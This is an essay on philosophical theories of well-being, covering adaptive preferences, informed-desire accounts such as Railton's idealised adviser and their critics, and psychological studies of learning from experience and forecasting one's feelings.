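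Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) describes the standard example of a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his career, because she believes that a wife should. Suppose her parents took her brothers' ambitions seriously and laughed at hers. Her deference fails Christman's test if remembering this makes her angry, and passes if she is grateful for what she regards as a sound upbringing. Christman accepts this result because he sets no limit on what an autonomous person may want. Critics see it as a refutation of his view if they think that nobody can autonomously give her own wishes less weight than her husband's.

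Christman's test does better with a convert. A woman who joins a church after a year of reading and long talks with a friend has broken sharply with her past, but she can describe how she changed without embarrassment. A man whose recruiters isolated him and kept him short of sleep for a month may describe that month with gratitude, but exhaustion and isolation distort thinking, so his gratitude is weak evidence of genuine endorsement while they last. If he leaves, sleeps, hears from the group's critics for several years and still believes, his endorsement is more credible. According to Wilkinson, Sumner holds that a person can genuinely endorse something even after non-autonomous indoctrination, and George Sher has used responsiveness to reasons as the mark of genuine endorsement. Sher's criterion seems right about the convert, although it makes her history less important than Christman's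 test does.

The last case is a woman who grew up in a remote fishing village with affectionate parents and has never wanted to leave. Nobody bullied or deceived her, and she thinks of her childhood with pleasure, so her desire to stay easily passes Christman's test. If she has a problem, it is ignorance, as with the orphan who trained as a monk. Christman's test can't detect this because it looks at how a desire formed, and a desire with an innocent history can still rest on ignorance.

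The deferential wife is a harder case because her upbringing may have shaped both her desire to defer and how she reflects on it. Christman excludes distorted reflection, but he then has to say what counts as distortion. If he means only conditions that stop a person from thinking clearly, such as terror or exhaustion, a calm woman who learned early that her wishes matter less will pass his test. If he also excludes bad standards, he needs an independent view of which standards are bad, and the test no longer depends only on her own point of view. Upbringing and circumstance shape everyone's standards, including those of the critic who thinks the wife is servile. Reflecting in different company and at different times helps somewhat, because a conclusion she reaches only in her mother's kitchen is suspect, but much of her upbringing will still influence her wherever she reflects.

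### The worry about paternalism

Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders who call poor women's preferences adaptive tend to conclude that the women cannot choose for themselves. Often a woman is making the best of bad options. A mother who gives her husband the largest share of the food may do it because the family lives on his wages, and she may know perfectly well that she is hungry. Uma Narayan makes a similar point in "Minds of Their Own" (2002) about a community of Muslim women in Old Delhi. The women complained that veiling was uncomfortable and limited their lives, but they also saw value in it and knew what they would lose by refusing.

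One reply is that these women do not have adaptive preferences in the sense used here. The hungry mother still wants food, and a helper can often discover this by asking what she would choose if her family would lose nothing by it. The reply is correct, but outsiders do mistake such women's preferences for adaptive ones, so the warning remains useful.

One can also doubt that a preference reflects a person's good without claiming a right to override it. Khader herself keeps the concept of adaptive preferences. Roughly, she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, arose in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She wants outsiders to work out with the women concerned what should change. This avoids treating poor women as incompetent, but it requires a view of flourishing that some of them may dispute.

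Tiberius adds that a helper who is right about what would be good for someone can still do harm by acting on it, because the person may feel disrespected and stop trusting the helper. Tiberius would discount or override someone's values only if they are truly harmful to that person, the person is capable of changing, and the helper is well placed to judge both and has a suitable relationship with her. Tiberius would be stricter about more intrusive help. On this view, it takes far less evidence to justify offering Meena a place in an evening class than to justify removing her from her home. The offer would also be informative, since a person who wants little only because she has had few options may want more when she has more options.

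### Endorsement over time

On Sumner's account, a person's well-being can change as quickly as her opinion of her life. Tiberius and Raibley try to avoid this by looking at what she values over the years. For Tiberius, a person must succeed by the standards of her values and go on thinking that those standards matter to how her life goes, and the total over time is what counts. Her example Bob cares most about his work and his family and never has enough time for both. He would gain little by abandoning either and would probably get more from moderate success at both. If he did nothing but work, he would be likely to lose his health and eventually do worse work.

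According to Raibley, to value something a person must care about it stably, treat it as a reason, know well enough what it is, and see her attitude to it as part of who she is and wants to be. She benefits only when she helps to bring about what she values. If loggers stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest, a man who wanted them to stop benefits only if he helped, for example by raising money for the campaign.

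Raibley thinks this leaves few easy ways to increase well-being, because it is hard to change what one really cares about. He is probably right about people who try to do this to themselves, but Meena's family had her whole childhood to change what she cared about.

A value can also be stable and still be bad for the person who holds it. Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias argued that goals unsuited to a person's emotional nature are not fully her values, because she is unlikely to keep identifying with them. Raibley answers that Lynn might keep disowning her desires indefinitely. He also discusses Daniel Haybron's case of Claudia, a lawyer who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She has both and regrets nothing, but she is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, which she also considers worthwhile. If her well-being depended only on success by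 her own standards, she would be doing very well.

Raibley therefore ends with a broader theory. Realising one's values is central to well-being, but so are being healthy and happy, and having values that respond to experience and do not conflict with drives and emotions one cannot easily change. Claudia ignores the evidence of her own misery. Lynn's success in avoiding women brings her relief but no joy, and Raibley takes the lack of joy as a bad sign. Both would do better to change their values, since they cannot easily change their feelings.

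When a person's values conflict, it is not always clear which she should give up. Tiberius describes Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. A friend might urge him to find another church, but he may be unable to shake the belief that he would be damned, or he may not care much about romance. If Meena is undernourished, Raibley can say that she is worse off for it, whatever she approves of. But if she is healthy, cheerful and at peace with her life, he has little reason to say that anything is wrong.

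### A procedure and its failures

A woman who wonders whether to trust her own approval of, say, running the family shop could go through these steps.

1. She writes down why she approves of it, and sets aside the reasons that concern only duty or other people's good.
2. She asks herself the question again over several months, in different moods and away from the people whose opinion she fears.
3. She compares her answer with how the work affects her health and mood, and notices whether a good week brings her pleasure or only relief.
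4. She recalls how she came to want it, and asks whether she would be content for someone to bring her daughter to want it in the same way.
5. She tries, as cheaply as she can, something that she ruled out long ago, and sees whether an old wish returns.

If she still approves of her life after all this, she has fairly good reason to trust her approval. But someone whose upbringing has shaped her wants, her feelings and her way of reflecting may get through the first four steps without noticing anything wrong. She may also be unable to take the fifth, since women like Meena, who most need to try other options, usually have the fewest.

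The procedure can also raise false alarms. A pianist whose father bullied her into practising may hate how she came to the piano and still be right that playing is good for her now. A woman who is hard to please may withhold approval from an excellent life. The procedure is no use to a baby, or to anyone else who cannot reflect in this way. It also would not have helped the woman in Sumner's example while she still trusted her partner, because she could not have discovered the missing fact by reflecting.

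## Is a person's good what she would want if she knew all the facts?

Many philosophers have proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. This proposal bases her good on her own wants while allowing that her present wants may be mistaken. Critics have raised many objections to it. Sobel, who wrote one of the main attacks, still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

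### From competent judges to full information

Mill's competent judges were real people. He said in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation, that pleasure is more desirable. This test shows a person what experienced people prefer, but she may be an exception. In Sobel's version, she is the judge. If she is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her, whatever else is true of the two. Sidgwick extended the test to options she has not tried by using a forecast that is emotional as well as intellectual.

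In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind when it bears on what she does. Nobody praises or blames her, so any change comes from the information alone. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this treatment. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was three. His aversion is irrational if it would fade as he kept picturing how gentle most dogs are, and rational if it would persist.

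Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, points out that Brandt required only the information available to people at the time. Loeb (1995) objected that limiting the information to the science of a person's own day would make her good depend on how far science had advanced. A woman in 1900 might have kept wanting to smoke after reviewing everything then known about tobacco, even though smoking was bad for her.

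### Railton's A and A+

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) removes the limit on the person's information. He also defines her good by what her informed self would advise, rather than by what that self would want for herself. His definition has four steps.

1. Start with an actual person, A, and his present wants.
2. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. He is now A+, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means.
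3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
4. Identify the facts about A and his situation that lead A+ to this answer. They give A what Railton calls an objective interest, and a thing is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one.

The third step is necessary because A+ may want very different things for himself than for A. For example, A+ already knows everything, so he doesn't want to learn more, but he may well want A to want more knowledge.

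Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows exactly how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all of this into account, he would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie and the milk he craves is not. (Lonnie might also discover this by trial, with no adviser at all.)

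Railton says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the condition of his body, the tastes he has and could acquire, and what each drink would do to him. Lonnie-Plus's wish is a sign that the fluids are good for Lonnie, but it doesn't make them good for him. It would be odd if it did, since Lonnie-Plus is imaginary. Railton compares him to someone who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The chance explains the judgement, not the other way round. The facts about Lonnie also explain why he remains listless while Tad, another dehydrated traveller, perks up after drinking the clear fluids he happens to want.

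Such facts could clearly make fluids good as a means to feeling better, but Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how they could make anything good in itself. He imagines David, who is also miserable abroad and is about to turn on the radio, though there is only boring news. David doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and Zhuang stipulates that listening to music is good in itself for him. Zhuang thinks Railton can explain this in only three ways, all unsatisfactory. If only the idealised David can tell that music is good for him, the account seems to say that David's good is whatever David thinks it is. If we infer that music is good for David from his already being a fan, his good depends on his present state of mind and is not independent of him. If we infer it from the fact that he would become a fan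 once informed, the actual David, who may feel nothing about music, has no reason to go to the festival.

Railton can answer the second point because he requires only that a person's good be independent of what anyone thinks it is. David's tastes are facts about David, and he can be as wrong about them as Lonnie is about his thirst. Railton can also say that the ability to acquire a taste is a fact about the actual person, so the third point is serious only if David would get nothing out of the festival this evening, as Griffin would get nothing out of caviar. The first point is mistaken because there can be a fact about what the adviser would say even if we don't know it.

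Railton puts no limit on what the adviser may want. He accepts that some people may need unappetising things to flourish, and he would rather call such things immoral or ugly than insist they could never be good for anyone.

### Can one person know what all her possible lives are like?

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could be the adviser that the theory needs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

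1. The adviser's preferences settle what is best for a person only if the adviser fully appreciates every life open to her.
2. Some lives are such that the adviser can fully appreciate them only by living them.
3. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like for her.
4. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the lives differently at different times, and nothing determines which judgement counts.
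5. So there is no single viewpoint from which she can compare all the lives.

Sobel illustrates the third premise with first kisses. Once a person has kissed someone, she can no longer find out what a first kiss with anyone else would be like. The problem is worse for whole lives. Suppose a woman could become a nun or a nightclub singer. If the adviser lives as the singer first, she will enter the convent with memories that the woman would not have had if she had simply become a nun. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, she may think as a nun that a singer's life is empty, and as a singer that the convent is a waste. Restoring all her memories at the end doesn't obviously help, because she then has to weigh two sets of convictions without sharing either.

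The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* and collects several replies. Anton Tupa rejects the second premise. He thinks a good enough description would let the adviser assess a life without living it, because he can't see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". That is hard to believe about pineapple, since people eat it for its taste. Stephen Campbell suggests that the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Gwern rejects the demand that the adviser never make a mistake, because no agent following any moral theory could meet it.

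Gwern's reply is a good one if the adviser's preference is only a sign of what is good for the woman, since a sign can be useful and sometimes wrong. It is less convincing if the preference is what makes something good for her. The preference then has authority because the adviser knows what the options are really like, as Sobel later stressed, and an adviser who is wrong about the convent has less of that authority. It may be better to accept that the theory sometimes gives no answer. If some well-informed versions of the woman would recommend the convent and others the stage, perhaps neither life is better for her. Few people who have faced such a choice would find that surprising, though it would be a problem for a theory that promised a complete ranking.

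### Why should she listen to the adviser?

Rosati makes two objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her article. In the first, Rosati grants that the adviser could exist. A person's good must connect with what she cares about, but to appreciate all her options, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser has to empathise with them, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what her adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like it.

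Rosati's second objection is that the adviser could not exist. Choosing between ice cream flavours doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity also means choosing which sensibilities to keep. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she already has a certain sort of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either life. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

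On the first objection, Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers want. Railton expected they would. Someone who is unsure whether a thing is good for her usually suspects that she doesn't know enough, and he thought that if she became vividly convinced she would reject it when fully informed, she would count this against pursuing it. This seems right for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and would welcome advice. It is less clear for Miserable Maud, who would dismiss any adviser who did not share her faith.

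In a related objection, Rosati argues that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies by counting her ideals among her motives. On this view, a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder has a reason of her own to listen to an adviser with more empathy. But the reply does not provide such a reason for a tactless woman who lacks that wish.

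Loeb explains why the theory is hard to repair. People find it attractive because it seems to respect both the intuition that a person's good must be able to move her and the intuition that she can be mistaken about it and needs knowledge to get it right. Loeb argues that no single theory can do justice to both. Brandt's limited information leaves too many mistakes uncorrected, while Railton's unlimited information produces an adviser whose wishes may not move the actual person. If Loeb is right, any change that makes the adviser wiser tends to make her less like the person she advises.

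### Does the information need an independent truth to track?

Enoch's watch argument, from "Why Idealize?" (2005), is part of a dilemma for desire theorists. If they rely on a person's actual desires, they have an obvious rationale, because those desires connect her good with her as she is, but they must say that the disastrous marriage would be good for the woman who longs for it. If they rely on informed desires, they get better answers, but Enoch sees no reason to add the information except that it makes her desires better at detecting what is good for her independently of them. Adding it only because the answers improve would be ad hoc.

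Sobel answers with the example of a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The experimenters might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. They can take all these precautions double-blind, so that nobody adjusts the test to reach a favoured result. The precautions help to reveal what each flavour tastes like to her, and we can see why they are useful without assuming that one flavour is already her favourite independently of what she prefers.

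This shows that a person can have a reason to correct her preferences without believing in an independent standard of what she ought to prefer. It does not show that her preference makes the ice cream good for her, because a hedonist could run the same test to find out which flavour gives her the most pleasure. Sobel doesn't claim otherwise. He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to produce familiar answers would be unlikely to choose an all-knowing adviser, since critics constantly complain that nobody can find out what such an adviser would say.

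Enoch was not persuaded, and he returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had originally allowed that a theorist may have a good reason to idealise if she is proposing to revise our ordinary thinking about value instead of describing it. According to Sobel, many leading defenders of informed desires, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind. Railton can also reply that his adviser does track something, namely the facts about Lonnie.

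### Which adviser?

A person could become better informed in many ways, and they might leave her wanting different things. Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values*. His subject is everything that is valuable from a person's point of view, not only her own well-being, but the difficulty arises for both. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideally informed self has read the novel, that self will regard it as a revelation, but she now regards it as brainwashing. No further fact seems to settle which description is correct.

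One might discount any influence that would have persuaded a person whatever its message, such as an orator who could have convinced her of anything. Carlsmith points out that this would also count against her love for her family and home town, since she would have loved a different family and town if she had grown up with them.

The order in which a person learns things may also affect what she ends up wanting. We know fairly well what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him, and Railton suggests we might work towards Lonnie-Plus through a long series of small corrections like this one. He adds that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he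 had met someone else that year, he might now value quite different things. An adviser who had eventually met everyone and read everything might get over such accidents, but nobody knows whether they would.

More information may not resolve a conflict between values. A woman can know exactly what her career and her children will each require of her and still not know which to put first. Carlsmith considers letting her choose the method for settling such conflicts, but she may be torn about methods too, or may favour one that would lock in her present errors. Letting her idealised self choose the method is circular, because we need a method to say who that self is. Requiring the idealised self to approve of how she came about doesn't help either, since a thoroughly brainwashed woman may approve of her brainwashing.

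Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over a person only if she chooses to give it to them. This is plausible when she is deciding whether to be an altruist, but much less plausible when Lonnie is choosing a drink, because the milk would make him feel worse whether or not he had chosen to defer to anyone. Disagreement among a person's hypothetical selves matters most when her ideals are at stake, and least when all those selves would notice the same physical effect, such as a stomach ache.

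### What a partly informed person can find out

Carlsmith also suggests that a person may reasonably defer to a process that is better than her present judgement, even if it is not ideal. Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply only to theories that require full information. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Similarly, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends only theories based on informed preferences.

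Suppose Nora, a nurse, wants to move to a seaside town where she has spent several happy summers. She cannot consult Nora-Plus, but she can ask what she would want if she knew one or two more facts. She can spend a week there in February, find out what the hospital is like to work in, and talk to people with similar tastes who moved there two years ago. Sobel observes that nobody thinks it strange to ask the locals which restaurants are good. If Nora no longer wants to move after seeing the town in winter, she wanted it only as she had imagined it. If she still wants to, she has somewhat better reason to trust that desire.

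This modest procedure avoids much of the trouble with A+. Nora has to compare only two lives, and the person she will be when she comes home in March is familiar enough that she cares now what that person will think. She can also guard a little against the effects of order by asking one friend to start with the case for moving and another to start with the case against it. But her information may have gaps that nobody alive could fill, and she cannot learn from a week in February what ten years there would do to her. If she knows all she can and still wants both the sea and a home near her sister, she has to decide which matters more to her without further facts to help.

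Railton also warns that if we inform someone to find out what she would want, the information may alter the desires it was supposed to reveal. He adds that even asking people about their preferences, or getting them to reflect on them, tends to change the answers. He thinks that anyone who measures people's interests therefore needs a "perturbation theory", an account of how measuring those interests disturbs them, but he does not regard the difficulty as a reason for scepticism about what is good for people.

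A friend who wants to know whether Nora really wants to move to a new town might describe its winter storms so vividly that Nora becomes frightened and says she would rather stay where she is. She may now understand the town better, or she may just be frightened. To find out, the friend could wait a few weeks and ask again, or have someone who enjoys the winters there describe the same storms to her. If Nora's answer depends on who described the storms, it is weak evidence of what she would want if she knew what living there was like.

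## How does a person learn from experience, and how well does she predict what she will feel?

Most people who find out what is good for them do it by trying things. They take a job or rent a flat, notice how they feel, and stay or leave. Railton thinks this ordinary process tends to bring what people want closer to what is good for them, without an idealised adviser. Psychologists have tested parts of this process by asking people to predict their feelings and comparing the predictions with what those people, or others like them, later report.

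### What Lonnie does next

In Railton's story, Lonnie gives in to his craving, drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. He still wants something familiar, and when he sees a 7-Up sign in a shop window, he eagerly drinks two bottles, even though the soda is lukewarm. Within a few hours his mood is improving. He buys more on the way back to his hotel, finds the taste consoling that night, and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he has some tendency to look for 7-Up. If he can't find any, he may settle for a local lime soda or the fizzy mineral water he used to scorn. After several more trips, he wants clear drinks when he feels ill and has an aversion to milk.

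In what Railton calls the wants/interests mechanism, a person acts on a want, feels better or worse afterwards, and connects the feeling with what she did. She keeps the wants that leave her feeling better and gradually loses the others. Lonnie doesn't have to learn that he was dehydrated for this to work. He bought the first bottle because he was homesick, and he may always believe that 7-Up is special. The facts about his body still shape his wants, because they determine how he feels after each drink.

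The argument that people have such a mechanism is evolutionary. Humans act mainly on wants rather than instincts, so they would probably have died out if meeting their essential needs hadn't made them more likely to feel good. Railton admits that this argument has a "breezy plausibility", like the argument that human eyes must be able to detect things the size and shape of our predators. The evolutionary argument supports a mechanism good enough for survival, and it is most convincing about food, rest and company.

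Railton extends the mechanism to less basic interests. An undergraduate who thinks mathematics suits him takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. But Railton expects the mechanism to become less reliable as the link between an interest and a feeling becomes less direct. This limit is serious because a career affects a person through thousands of small events, and her boss, commute and sleep also affect how she feels at her desk.

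### Where the feedback goes wrong

Lonnie was lucky that the shop sold 7-Up. A person gets no feedback about an alternative she never tries, and she may be comfortable enough that she never looks for one. Railton thinks people commonly live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

Lonnie was also lucky that the milk made him feel worse so quickly. If it had taken a month, he would have enjoyed the milk and had no reason to connect it with his illness. Sugar is a real example. Railton notes that people have kept eating more of it even in societies that regard it as a health hazard. The pleasure is immediate, while the harm arrives years later and has many other possible causes. Railton also points out that human motives evolved in circumstances very different from ours, so they may not even lead us to what would give us the most pleasure.

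Even prompt and plentiful feedback can mislead a person who mistakes its cause. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (Millgram 1993) describes Pat, a dancer who supported herself by waiting tables in New York. She started each job with enthusiasm, but soon found things to hate about it, fought with the boss and lost the job. Each job lasted less time than the one before. She cried constantly and could not manage to pay her rent or run errands. She took a long time to see that waitressing itself was making her miserable, perhaps because she could always blame the particular restaurant. She finally noticed that other parts of her life were going well and easily. On the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order, and she later went to work for an architect and danced in the evenings.

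Culture partly makes up for these failures, because people can learn from many others' experience and don't each have to discover which berries are poisonous. But Railton warns that a culture can also instil wants that conflict with people's interests. It can even teach them to discount the feedback. Meena's longing to stay at school was a sign that something was missing, but her family taught her to be ashamed of it.

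### Pleasure as evidence

Lonnie's wants change by association, without his having to think about them. Millgram is interested in people who reason from their experience, such as Michelle, who works for a company that looks after office plants. One of her trees had lost almost all its leaves, and to avoid the expense of replacing it she pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone. It recovered, and she was surprised by how thrilling she found this. She concluded that she likes the challenge of reviving living things through her own skill and perseverance, and she wants her next job to offer it.

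Michelle at first cared about the tree only as a way to save her company money, but she came to care about reviving plants for its own sake and could give her reasons. Millgram calls this kind of reasoning practical induction. It moves from particular judgements, such as "reviving this tree was worth doing", to a general one, such as "reviving living things is worth doing".

On Millgram's account, pleasure provides the particular judgements, because it is a judgement that what one is experiencing is desirable. It is similar to the judgement a man makes when he opens the refrigerator and sees milk. He believes there is milk there without inferring it from his other beliefs, and although he could be wrong, seeing the milk is good evidence. Millgram uses "pleasure" to mean the feeling of being drawn into an activity and not having to force oneself, which need not involve any special sensation.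 A person can therefore fail to notice it, as a depressed man can fail to notice that he is depressed, and may recognise it only later or when a friend points it out.

If Millgram is right, pleasure is a sign that something is worth pursuing, and the hedonist mistakes it for the goal. Millgram compares the hedonist to someone who notices that inquiry usually leaves people more convinced of things and infers that they were seeking conviction, when they were seeking the truth. Similarly, Michelle wants to tend trees, and her pleasure helped her see that she should.

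The obvious objection is that Michelle has only made an ordinary induction about pleasure. On this account, she already wanted pleasure, has learned that reviving trees pleases her, and predicts that it will do so again, so she has found a new way to get something she already wanted. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of the later book in which Millgram develops the view, states the objection using a rule proposed by Gilbert Harman. Under this rule, we should not credit someone with practical reasoning when theoretical reasoning is enough to reach the conclusion. If a man has enjoyed many pints of Guinness, he can predict that he will enjoy the next one. He then needs only a desire for that sort of beer to be motivated to go to the pub.

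Millgram has two replies. In the book, according to Buckareff, he argues that a prediction leads to action only if the person already has a desire that matches it, and in an unfamiliar area of life she often has none. Michelle had no desire concerning half-dead trees, so on this view her prediction could not have led her to act. Buckareff is not certain that this answers the objection. A hedonist will say that Michelle did have a suitable desire, because the desire for pleasure is general enough to match any prediction about what will be pleasant.

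The earlier reply is meant to show that nobody could live by that general desire alone. Millgram imagines someone who can't help being convinced by well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men with attaché cases. If she sought them out just to gain convictions, knowing why they convinced her, they would soon stop convincing her. Similarly, he thinks, once a person believes that her pleasure has nothing to do with whether a thing is worth having, the pleasure becomes hollow and soon disappears. This is plausible for friendship and for Michelle's trees, but much less so for a hot bath, which remains pleasant even to someone who sees little value in baths. So the objection probably succeeds for simple bodily pleasures, but not for many of the activities people build their lives around.

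Whether pleasure is a sign of what is good for a person or the goal itself affects what she should do when she learns what causes it. Suppose Michelle discovers that her employer has been replacing her dying trees with healthy ones at night to keep her cheerful. If her pleasure was evidence that she had found work worth doing, she has lost most of that evidence. But if she wanted only pleasure, and her employer plans to continue, she just needs to forget what she saw so that she can keep enjoying the work.

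Millgram also considers whether boredom shows that pleasure is a poor kind of observation. The more often a man sees milk in the refrigerator, the surer he is that it is there, but the more often he repeats a pleasure, the less he enjoys it. But the twentieth cup of milk really is less desirable than the first, and his boredom correctly registers the change. Similarly, someone whose bank charges three dollars for each statement will see less money in the account each time she asks for one, and each statement will be correct. Michelle's fiftieth tree, however, may be as well worth saving as her first, and if saving it doesn't thrill her, she may have got used to the work. To find out, she could see whether the pleasure returns after a few weeks away, and whether she still minds when a tree dies.

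### The cost of explaining a preference

A person who wants to learn from her feelings might try to work out why she has them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are bad at this. The essay *The limits of introspection* quotes their conclusion that people do not use true introspection when they report what caused their responses. Instead, people rely on their own theories about what would plausibly cause such a response.

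Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether looking for reasons also makes people's preferences worse. Forty-nine college students rated brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than the others did. In a second study, 243 students chose courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with experts. But it is not clear that these students made a mistake, since a student who disagrees with the experts about jam may still be the better judge of which one she should eat.

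Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, avoided this difficulty by having each person judge her own choice later. They recruited 43 women at the University of Virginia and showed each five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope. They randomly assigned 22 women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 to write about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and was unexpectedly offered one to take home, which she chose while nobody was watching.

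Of the women who had not given reasons, 95 per cent chose one of the paintings, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter who did not know which group each woman was in reached 40 of them by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a standardised scale, those who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others +0.26. The test statistics imply a fairly large difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, but in a sample this small the true effect could be much smaller.

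Wilson and colleagues think it is hard to put into words what is good about a Monet but easy to say something nice about a cartoon. The women gave roughly twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. The researchers think the women then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and returned to their usual taste once they had forgotten the reasons. The data fit this explanation but do not establish it. Only eight of the women who gave reasons took a humorous poster, and the researchers reached only six of those eight. The effect seemed stronger in women who had taken few art courses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

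Wilson and colleagues limit their warning to reflection in which people try to explain their feelings. They cite evidence that people who attend to a feeling without trying to explain it do not distort it in this way. They also expect no harm when a person's real reasons are easy to state, as when she judges a can opener. A woman who tests her approval of her life by writing down her reasons should therefore distrust a change of mind that comes straight from the writing. She can put the list away and see whether she still feels the same a month later.

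### How long will it hurt?

Pat was slow to see what was making her unhappy. Before an event happens, people may also misjudge how unhappy it will make them. A prediction of what one will feel, and for how long, is called an affective forecast. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long bad events would affect them.

In the first study, 532 psychology students at the University of Texas rated how happy they were "in general" on a scale from one to seven. The 194 who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their predictions averaged 3.89. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the previous two months averaged 5.42, and those with older break-ups averaged 5.46. So the predictions were too low by about one and a half points,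 or one standard deviation. Students who had been through a break-up were no less happy than those who had not.

Students who were single, by contrast, predicted quite accurately how happy they would be six months into a relationship. They guessed 5.79, and students in relationships averaged 5.91 if they had been together for up to six months and 5.71 if longer. The researchers had expected this asymmetry. They think the mind has a kind of immune system that rationalises and reinterprets bad events, and that people don't allow for it because it works best when they don't notice it. Someone who decides that her former partner was never right for her would feel less consoled if she knew she was deciding it to feel better.

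In the tenure study, assistant professors at the university's College of Liberal Arts predicted how happy they would be at various times after getting or being denied tenure. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues compared these forecasts with reports from former assistant professors whom the college had considered for promotion between 1984 and 1994. Here too, the forecasters overestimated how long failure would make them unhappy. The remaining studies concerned an election defeat, negative feedback on the participant's personality, an account of a child's death and rejection by an employer. In the last of these, people expected to feel equally bad whether a single interviewer or a whole panel rejected them, although a single interviewer's rejection should have been easier to dismiss.

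Both the break-up study and the tenure study compared one group's predictions with a different group's feelings. Some of the students who had been through a break-up had probably ended the relationship themselves and been glad to, while the forecasters may have imagined being left. This is less of a problem in the tenure study, since hardly anyone wants to be refused tenure. But the former professors who took the refusal worst may have been the hardest to trace or the least willing to answer a questionnaire. The forecasters in the break-up study had no experience of what they were predicting, so their mistake is compatible with Railton's view that people learn about their interests by living through things.

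Serious illness is a harder test because it does not go away. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared 49 patients on dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail, with healthy people of the same age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants recorded their mood whenever a handheld computer prompted them, so the results did not depend on memory or on a general opinion of their lives. The patients' average mood was slightly lower, but not significantly so. Before that week, both groups estimated their mood in a typical week. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the patients averaged 0.78 and the healthy people 0.67 on a five-step scale, again not a significant difference. Healthy people who imagined living on dialysis underestimated how well they would adapt.

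The patients made the corresponding mistake. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they thought they would have been in a much better mood if they had never had kidney disease. Their experience of dialysis taught them little about how they would have felt without the disease.

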